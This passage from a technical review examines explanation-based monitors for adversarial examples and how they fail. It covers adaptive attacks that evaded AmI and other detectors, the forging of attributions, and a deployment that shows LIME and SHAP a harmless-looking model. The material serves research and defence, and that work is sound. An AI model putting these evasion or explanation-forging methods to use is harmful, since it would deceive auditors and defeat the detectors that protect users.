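$$D = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} |\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')|.$$

The monitor flags a sample if the drift is large or if the most influential features have changed. In a test on 2,000 samples, it detected 72.1% of adversarial examples for the LSTM and 71.4% for the GRU, with false alarm rates of 15.5% and 13.9%.

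A defender could not use this monitor as it stands, because calculating the drift requires the original input, and the defender receives only the perturbed one. The false alarms also seem to be perturbed inputs on which the attack failed, rather than clean traffic. In a smaller experiment, Maseno and colleagues counted a sample as adversarial only if the perturbation had changed the model's prediction. The results of the larger test imply that they counted about 37% of the LSTM's samples and 47% of the GRU's as adversarial, which matches how often FGSM changed each model's prediction. Anyone who had both versions of an input could identify every successful attack by comparing the model's two predictions, without using attributions.

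The experiment is still evidence that attributions tend to shift more when the prediction changes. Maseno and colleagues present drift as a supporting signal and acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the explanations.

### Covering parts of an image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, covered parts of images, much as LIME does, but used the results to look for instability. They slid a small dark square across each image and measured the classifier's uncertainty at every position. If p_ij is the probability of class j when the square is at position i, the uncertainty at that position is

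$$H_i = \sum_{j} p_{ij}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p_{ij}}.$$

The overall score, H, is the average of these values over all positions. H is zero if the classifier always assigns all the probability to one class. With ten classes, H reaches its maximum of about 3.32 if the classifier always assigns them equal probability. The monitor flags images with a high H.

The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 96% accuracy, using a square of 7×7 pixels. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. JSMA is an attack that changes a few pixels, and BIM is an iterative form of FGSM, much like PGD.

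| Attack | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack, and a defender would not know which attack to expect. They also did not test an adaptive attack.

DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, where covering a few pixels can easily change the class again. PGD and BIM can continue well past the boundary, and their images are often about as stable as clean ones. The high uncertainty that the monitor responds to may therefore be a sign that an image is close to the boundary, as some clean images are.

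### The case of AmI

The best-documented failure of an explanation-based monitor is that of AmI, which Tao, Ma and colleagues designed for face recognition in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). They assumed that a network recognizes an ordinary face by attributes people can also see, such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial example works through neurons that don't correspond to such attributes.

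To find the neurons tied to noses, for example, they replaced the nose in one photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed most. They also copied the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed least. They called the neurons in both groups "witnesses" for the nose. The researchers repeated this for the mouth and each eye, using ten training images per attribute. In VGG-Face, a face recognition network, they found fewer than 20 witnesses per attribute in any layer, though each layer had 64 to 4,096 neurons.

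AmI then runs a second copy of the network in which it strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons. It changes a witness's activation v to

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \left(1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations and β controls how much the more active witnesses gain. If the two copies identify different people, AmI flags the image.

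Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and flagged 9.91% of clean images. Their further tests cast some doubt on the explanation. AmI still detected an average of 89% when it only weakened the other neurons, but 58% when it only strengthened the witnesses. Much of the effect may therefore have come from disturbing the network, since adversarial examples could be more sensitive to this than clean images. Repeating the test with randomly chosen neurons as witnesses would show whether the link to eyes and noses mattered.

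*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini used attacks that ignored AmI and repeated them on each image until one produced an adversarial example that AmI failed to flag. This worked for every image, with a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate on the resulting examples was therefore 0%, lower than its false alarm rate on clean images.

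Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objected that Carlini had evaluated AmI only on adversarial examples that had already evaded it. This is true, but an attacker with a copy of the system can also discard the failed attempts and submit only the one that works. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. AmI could therefore catch about 97% of individual attempts, in line with the original 94%, and still fail on every image.

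The same researchers could not reproduce AmI's results with its published setting of β = 60. In two versions of the test, AmI detected 19% and 40% of attacks that add a patch to the image, compared with the original 97% and 98%. The researchers matched the original figures only by choosing a different β for each attack.

Ma and Ye (2025) lowered β to 5 in a later version of the work, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. AmI then caught the three adversarial examples it had missed at 60. But it also flagged 92% of the images that the original network still classified correctly (4,948 of 5,385), so catching those three is little evidence that it can tell adversarial examples from other inputs.

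### Attacks designed for the monitor

A monitor is itself a model, so an attacker can look for inputs that fool both the classifier and the monitor. A test therefore needs an adaptive attack. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker has to design the attack after the defense is final, so if the developer then changes the defense, the test has to start again.

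Few monitors have passed such tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and bypassed all of them, many with attacks that were not tailored to the method. On simple datasets, evading the monitor required only slightly larger perturbations.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) tested a monitor retrained on adversarial examples that imitate the class scores of clean images. The monitor detected 62.7% of these examples, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Against an adaptive attack, it detected only 1.7%, which is lower than the share of clean images it wrongly flagged. Repeatedly retraining the monitor on the new examples did not solve the problem, because further attacks still evaded it.

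Even an adaptive test may be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how to circumvent 13 published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have defeated all 13, and the paper concludes that this kind of test cannot be automated.

None of this proves that the untested monitors would fail. Fidel and colleagues point out that it would be hard to adapt an attack to their monitor because SHAP values have no usable gradient, but that is weak protection, since Carlini defeated AmI without using any gradients from the monitor.

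In some cases, a mathematical guarantee can replace testing against attacks. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) covers classifiers that make many predictions, each from a different random group of input features, and return the most common answer. Only groups that contain a changed feature can give a different answer, so an attack that changes the overall result must make some of the changed features influential. For any such attack that changes at most T features, the method guarantees that at least a certain number of them appear among the features with the highest attributions.

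The guarantee does not cover attacks that change every pixel slightly. Although it helps an analyst find the changed features, it does not help them decide whether an attack has occurred, because clean inputs also have features with high attributions.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Researchers often test monitors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, but adversarial inputs are probably much rarer in actual use. Let r be the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

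$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}.$$

If Sharma and colleagues' detection rate (d = 99.48%) and false-alarm rate (f = 0.45%) for FGSM held for all traffic, only about one alarm in 46 would be correct on a network that produces a million flow records a day, 100 of them adversarial. The monitor would detect about 99 of the adversarial records, but it would also flag 0.45% of the other 999,900, which is about 4,500.

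| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.55% |
| 1 in 100 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% |

In the last case, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. A test with 10,000 clean records could barely measure that rate, because it would produce only one false alarm on average. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would also make the monitor miss more attacks.

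The alarms could still be useful because the monitor has narrowed the search from one record in 10,000 to one in 46. That may be enough if a slower automatic check can examine the flagged records, but it would not be enough if a person had to investigate each alarm or if the system blocked every flagged connection.

### Why an abnormal attribution is only a symptom

An unusual attribution shows that a prediction differs from those the monitor learned from, but the cause could be a new type of device, a faulty sensor or an ordinary misclassification rather than an attack. A faithful attribution should also change when the prediction does, because it then explains a different answer. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticize evaluations of attribution methods for largely ignoring such differences in the model's output. This can lead evaluators to mistake a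 weakness of the network for a weakness of the attribution method.

A change in attribution also does not identify the input feature that caused the error. Under PGD, the time between packets rose from 33rd to 4th among the most influential features of Sharma and colleagues' intrusion detector. This feature might have allowed the evasion, or its attribution might have risen because the attack changed other features that interact with it. Restoring its original value and running the detector again would help distinguish these possibilities. If the record still passed as benign, changing that feature was not necessary for the evasion.

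Even if restoring the value reversed the error, that would not explain why the model learned to depend on that feature. Fidel and colleagues suggest that their signatures reflect robust and non-robust features. In one example, the signature of a perturbed car kept some of the pattern typical of cars and gained some of that typical of cats. They call this speculation, and the AUC cannot confirm it, because the monitor would work equally well if the patterns had another origin.

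Some evasions may not show up in explanations. When an attacker evades the hypothetical intrusion detector by setting "time to live" to the usual office value, the attribution is highest for that feature, as it is for ordinary office traffic. The detector mistakenly relies on the feature in both cases, so a monitor trained on clean attributions would have no basis for flagging the connection.

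## How explanation methods can mislead

Monitors that use attributions, and researchers who use them to explain an evasion, need attributions that reflect what the model computed. Some attributions hardly depend on the model or change with each computation, and an attacker can manipulate others. Attributions can also depend on how a detector treats traffic that cannot exist. Explanations based on the smallest change that would alter a prediction are limited because finding that change is nearly the same problem as finding an attack.

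### Attributions that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether image attributions depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the attributions after each layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an attribution that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. In the other test, they compared attributions from normally trained networks with those from networks trained to memorize more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels.

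Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same result however many layers the researchers randomized. Its attributions looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained model. Outlines often coincide with the object in the image, so such an attribution can look like a good explanation.

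With several layers randomized, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attribution scores were no longer related to the original ones. Amich and Eshete's metrics for evasion depend entirely on those signs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. It tested pictures containing two items, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct item and gave visibly different results for a random network. This shows that the method can sometimes locate what a network uses, but it does not make the unchanged attributions in the original test informative. Moreover, any method whose output depends on the weights will pass, even if it ranks the input features wrongly.

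### Unstable and empty explanations

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six attribution methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. The researchers ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the most influential features. If Tᵢ is the set of the k highest-scoring features in run i, the overlap between two runs is

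$$\frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}.$$

They used the top ten features for three of the networks and the top 50 for DAMD, an Android detector that reads an app's full sequence of instructions.

Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) involve no randomness, so their overlap between runs was always 1. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a method designed for security) rely on random samples, and their average overlap was below 0.5 on every network. SHAP's average was 0.411 on the PDF detector and 0.007 on DAMD. In Amich and Eshete's study, however, SHAP values for a handwritten digit varied by only about 1% between runs.

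Part of the instability probably comes from using too few samples. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 samples per explanation, which is too few to determine the separate effects of the about 530,000 input features in the largest app in the DAMD data. More samples should make the results more stable, but LEMNA already needed about an hour to explain that app.

Methods based on random samples can also return nothing useful, because they need some of the altered inputs to change class. For one of the Android detectors, only 31% of benign apps produced enough class changes for a usable explanation. A few features can make an app look malicious, but removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. This is a serious problem for explaining evasion, because the detector classifies evasive programs as benign.

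### Two impossibility results

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not show how the model's output responds when an attacker changes an input feature, which is what matters in an evasion. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

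Suppose a detector's only input feature is the number of libraries a program imports. The detector gives a program with 10 imports a score of 0.4, and its average score on the reference programs is 0.6. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these scores, so the feature's attribution is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The attribution would be the same whether the score rises or falls as the number of imports increases from 10, so an attacker who wants a lower score can't tell from it whether to add or remove libraries.

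The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input. Let the sensitivity of this test be its probability of being right when the output does depend on the feature, and its specificity the probability of being right when it does not. Both are worst cases over all the models the person considers possible. Then

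$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1,$$

which is no better than flipping a coin, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The proof assumes that the model could have almost any shape away from the input, which is realistic for neural networks, and that some of the reference data lies there. Because a worst case does not show how often trained networks behave this badly, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was demanding because it concerned single pixels, which may barely affect the output.

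Their remedy is to query the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries can detect sensitivity to ten features more than 90% of the time, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Explaining an evasion can take far fewer queries. For example, testing every combination of ten changes to a malicious program takes 1,024.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, which arises when a detector is retrained. If packet and byte counts are so closely correlated that a detector can use either, one training run may produce a detector that relies mostly on packets, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on bytes. A feature ranking has to change between the two detectors to be faithful to each, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the two features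 unranked.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features were then reported as ties.

An explanation of one evasion concerns one trained detector, so this kind of instability does not undermine it. An average over 25 models could even hide the feature that this detector used. The result does limit general claims, such as that intrusion detectors of a certain type rely on packet counts. It also suggests caution about explaining a surrogate instead of its target. When Warnecke and colleagues trained surrogates to copy two of their detectors, the surrogates' ten most influential features overlapped with those of the originals by about 70% for Android malware and 55% for PDF files.

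### Manipulated explanations

An attacker can also interfere with the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") divides such attacks into three types. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction, an explanation-preserving attack does the reverse, and a dual attack changes both. The attacker may manipulate the input, the model, or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations.

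An explanation can change even when the prediction barely changes. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two input features, a and b. At a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the output depends only on a, so a gradient attribution gives a all the credit. Raising b by 0.02 gives b all the credit, although the output rises only from 1.00 to 1.01. Each attribution correctly describes the model's slope at its own input, but it would be a mistake to treat either as an account of how the model behaves nearby.

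Real networks have the same weakness. Vadillo and colleagues cite work by Amirata Ghorbani and others, who found that small changes to an input can drastically change an attribution without changing the prediction. One proposed reason is that the decision boundaries of complex models are not smooth, so the gradient's direction can change sharply over a short distance.

Xinyang Zhang and colleagues developed an attack that changes a network's prediction and also controls the explanation. As Warnecke and colleagues describe it, the network misclassifies the perturbed input, but the attribution stays very close to that of the original. Anyone comparing the two attributions to find the cause of the error would see almost no difference. The attack also directly threatens monitors that look for unusual attributions.

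LIME and SHAP have a further weakness because they query the model with artificial inputs. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that these inputs are easy to tell apart from real data. A dishonest developer can therefore build a system that uses one model for real inputs and a harmless-looking model for artificial ones, so that the explanation describes the harmless-looking model instead of the one that makes the real decisions.

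These attacks require different kinds of access. Deceiving LIME and SHAP requires replacing the detector, which malware authors usually cannot do, so this attack mainly concerns someone who audits a product on behalf of its buyers. The attacks on gradient methods require the model's parameters. Warnecke and colleagues add that attackers would have to adapt image-based methods to binary features and working code. They consider all six of their explanation methods vulnerable, but they base this on earlier studies and did not attack the methods themselves.

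Developers may even manipulate explanations by accident. Some train a model to produce attributions that agree with an expert's, hoping that the model will stop relying on accidental correlations. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this training resembles the methods for forging explanations. The model might learn to produce sensible attributions while still relying on the same correlations.

Researchers use the term "robustness" for incompatible requirements on explanations. Some want similar inputs to always have similar explanations, while others require this only when the predicted class stays the same. The second requirement suits evasion better, because evasion changes the prediction and a faithful attribution should change with it.

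Whether a false explanation deceives anyone depends on who reads it. Vadillo and colleagues argue that any combination of wrong prediction and wrong explanation can deceive a user without expertise, as in malware classification. An expert would notice most such errors, so the attacker needs an ambiguous case in which the wrong class has a reasonable justification. If nobody has time to check the prediction, as in a self-driving car, the explanation makes no difference. This framework is based on argument, not on tests with people. It suggests a particular risk for network traffic, because even experts cannot judge a flow record at a glance the way they can judge a photograph, and they may rely more on the explanation.

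### Scoring traffic that cannot exist

LIME and SHAP combine feature values without regard to what those values mean. Suppose a detector uses two features, the protocol and whether a connection contains a SYN flag, which only TCP has. To explain the detector's output for a TCP connection with the flag, SHAP may change the protocol to UDP and leave the flag in place. No real connection has this combination, so the detector's output for it depends on how the detector extrapolates from its training data.

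The table gives the scores of two detectors that agree on all possible traffic.

| Connection | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UDP, no flag (the reference) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TCP, no flag | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TCP, flag (the connection to explain) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| UDP, flag (impossible) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The Shapley values of the protocol and the flag are both 0.4 for Detector 1, but 0 and 0.8 for Detector 2. The two detectors' outputs match on every real connection, yet by these values the protocol matters only to Detector 1.

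El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) call this problem domain blindness in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They prove that an explanation method that queries only inputs obeying a given set of rules will give the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on those inputs. Their rules require, for example, that TCP flags be zero for protocols other than TCP and that a flow's average packet length lie between its minimum and maximum.

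They built versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT that take such rules into account, and compared them with the standard versions on four datasets and three types of model. Only the new versions of LIME and one form of SHAP repair every artificial input that breaks a rule. The others use more realistic reference inputs, but inputs between the reference and the one being explained may still break the rules.

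In six of 12 comparisons, standard LIME selected the same top features on every run. In those six, the protocol-aware version's top features had an average overlap of 0.575 between runs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the standard version had hidden real variability. But the protocol-aware version also draws its samples differently, which could itself make the results more variable, and the experiment did not separate the two changes.

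They also measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's attribution and the effect of replacing that feature with its average value. LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, and its average for the neural network fell from 0.28 to −0.07. The choice of artificial inputs can therefore reverse whether an explanation is judged faithful. The results don't establish which judgment is right, because replacing a feature with its average can also create impossible traffic.

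In their audit, El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the standard methods query the model with impossible traffic. That figure would show how serious the problem is in practice, and they leave it to future work.

The researchers measured how many evasions depend on breaking the rules. With an ε of 0.1, FGSM's success rate fell from 63.7% to 51.5% after they repaired the perturbed records. PGD's fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. Most of the evasions therefore did not depend on breaking these rules, although a record can satisfy all of them and still not correspond to any sequence of packets.

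Whether an explanation should be restricted to valid traffic depends on the attack. If the attacker must send real packets, the detector's response to impossible records is irrelevant. But if a study perturbs feature vectors without enforcing protocol rules, the attack may succeed because of how the detector responds to impossible records, and an explanation restricted to valid traffic would miss the cause.

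### The smallest change that corrects an error

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. Such explanations are computed in nearly the same way as evasion attacks, since both methods look for a small change that moves the input across the decision boundary.

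In *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018) used this similarity to explain a detector's ordinary errors. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on NSL-KDD to distinguish normal traffic from denial-of-service attacks and probes. The models were 93.6% and 95.5% accurate on test data. For each misclassified record, they searched for the closest record that the model would classify correctly, and treated the difference between the two records as the explanation.

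For a linear model, the smallest change has a simple formula. Suppose the weights are w = (2, 1) and an attack's score is 0.5 below the threshold for raising an alarm. The shortest change that raises the score by 0.5 is

$$\delta = \frac{0.5}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w = \frac{0.5}{5}\,(2, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.1).$$

Raising the first feature by 0.2 and the second by 0.1 increases the score by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, as required. According to this explanation, the detector missed the attack because the two features were too low by those amounts.

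The answer depends on how one measures the size of a change. The table gives the smallest change that causes the same error in the same model under each of four measures.

| Measure of size | Change to feature 1 | Change to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, with squared changes to feature 1 counted four times | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Largest change to any feature | 0.167 | 0.167 |
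| Sum of the changes | 0.25 | 0 |

The main reason for the error can be the first feature, the second, or both equally, depending on the measure. Marino and colleagues used squared distance after scaling every feature by its normal variation, which is a reasonable choice but not one the detector requires.

The results made sense to an expert. Both models misclassified normal connections as denial-of-service attacks when there were many connections to the same host, short durations and few successful logins. All of these connections had a duration of zero. Attacks misclassified as normal had fewer errors and more successful logins than the models associated with an attack.

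These explanations show what would change the model's answer, but not why the model learned that boundary. For example, zero duration may be typical of flooding attacks, or it may result from how the dataset's creators recorded them.

In a fragile model, the smallest change that corrects an error may not identify a meaningful feature. When Marino and colleagues plotted the misclassified records and their corrected versions in two dimensions, the two sets were almost indistinguishable. They present this as evidence that their method finds small changes. The same result would also be expected from a model with adversarial examples, because a meaningless change can correct such a model's errors as easily as it can cause them.

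Explaining a prediction and changing it have an exact logical relationship. A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those values guarantees the prediction, however the other features change. Any change to the input that alters the prediction must therefore alter at least one value in every sufficient reason.

Suppose a detector flags connections that occur at regular intervals and are also either encrypted or addressed to an unknown server. For a connection with all three properties, the smallest sufficient reasons for the flag are "regular and encrypted" and "regular and unknown server". An attacker can evade the detector by making the connections irregular, or by leaving them unencrypted and sending them to a known server. Each way of evading changes at least one property in every sufficient reason. Anyone who has the full list of ways to change a prediction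 can therefore work out all the reasons for it, in this narrow sense of "reason", and vice versa.

An adversarial example differs from a counterfactual explanation in whether the true class changes along with the model's output. A higher income may make a loan applicant a better borrower, so the bank is right to change its answer. But when a perturbation hides malware from a detector, the program is still malicious and the new classification is an error. The model's computation can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the model.

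### Making an attribution more credible

The easiest way to check an attribution is to compute it again on the same input. If the most influential features change between runs, the number of samples is too small or the method is unsuitable. A stable attribution can still be wrong, since a method that always highlights outlines would also give the same result each time. If the claim is about a type of detector rather than one trained copy, the researcher should also retrain the model and compare the attributions.

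A deletion test removes the k features with the highest attributions and measures the model's remaining score for its original answer, which should fall quickly as k grows. The table shows Warnecke and colleagues' results, averaged over their four networks. A lower deletion score is better, and a higher overlap means more stable results.

| Method | Deletion score | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
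| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 |

Gradients were perfectly stable but did slightly worse than LIME on the deletion test, so stability and deletion tests can't replace each other. Warnecke and colleagues deleted most features by setting them to zero, which can produce inputs unlike any real app or document. Zeroing may also favor integrated gradients, which often uses an input of zeros as its baseline. For an evasion, it is better to restore features to their values from before the attack, and to restore the same number of randomly chosen features as a control.

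Researchers can also check explanation methods against one another, but the methods often disagree. On the network that finds vulnerabilities in source code, all six methods selected different top-ten features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP for the same neural network on NSL-KDD, so either at least one of them describes that network poorly or they measure different things.

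Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are right if the methods share assumptions. The protocol-aware versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation above 0.9 on three datasets, but both used the same network and chose their reference inputs by the same rule. A causal intervention on the model's internal components gives more independent support, because it doesn't rely on an attribution formula.

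The most direct way to check an explanation method is to plant a known cause and see whether the method finds it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with two-object images in which the researchers chose which object determined the label. For an intrusion detector, a researcher could give all the malicious training traffic an unusual "time to live" value, confirm that changing this value evades the trained detector, and check whether the attribution method ranks that feature first.

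El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how highly LIME ranked the features that a perturbation had changed. The standard version ranked such a feature first in 6.4% of cases, and the protocol-aware version did so in 15.2%. The protocol-aware version also improved the average rank of the changed features from 73.0 to 41.2. Even with that version, an analyst who investigated only the top-ranked feature would have missed the perturbation in about 85% of cases. A perfect method might not always rank a changed feature first either, because a changed feature does not always influence the prediction.
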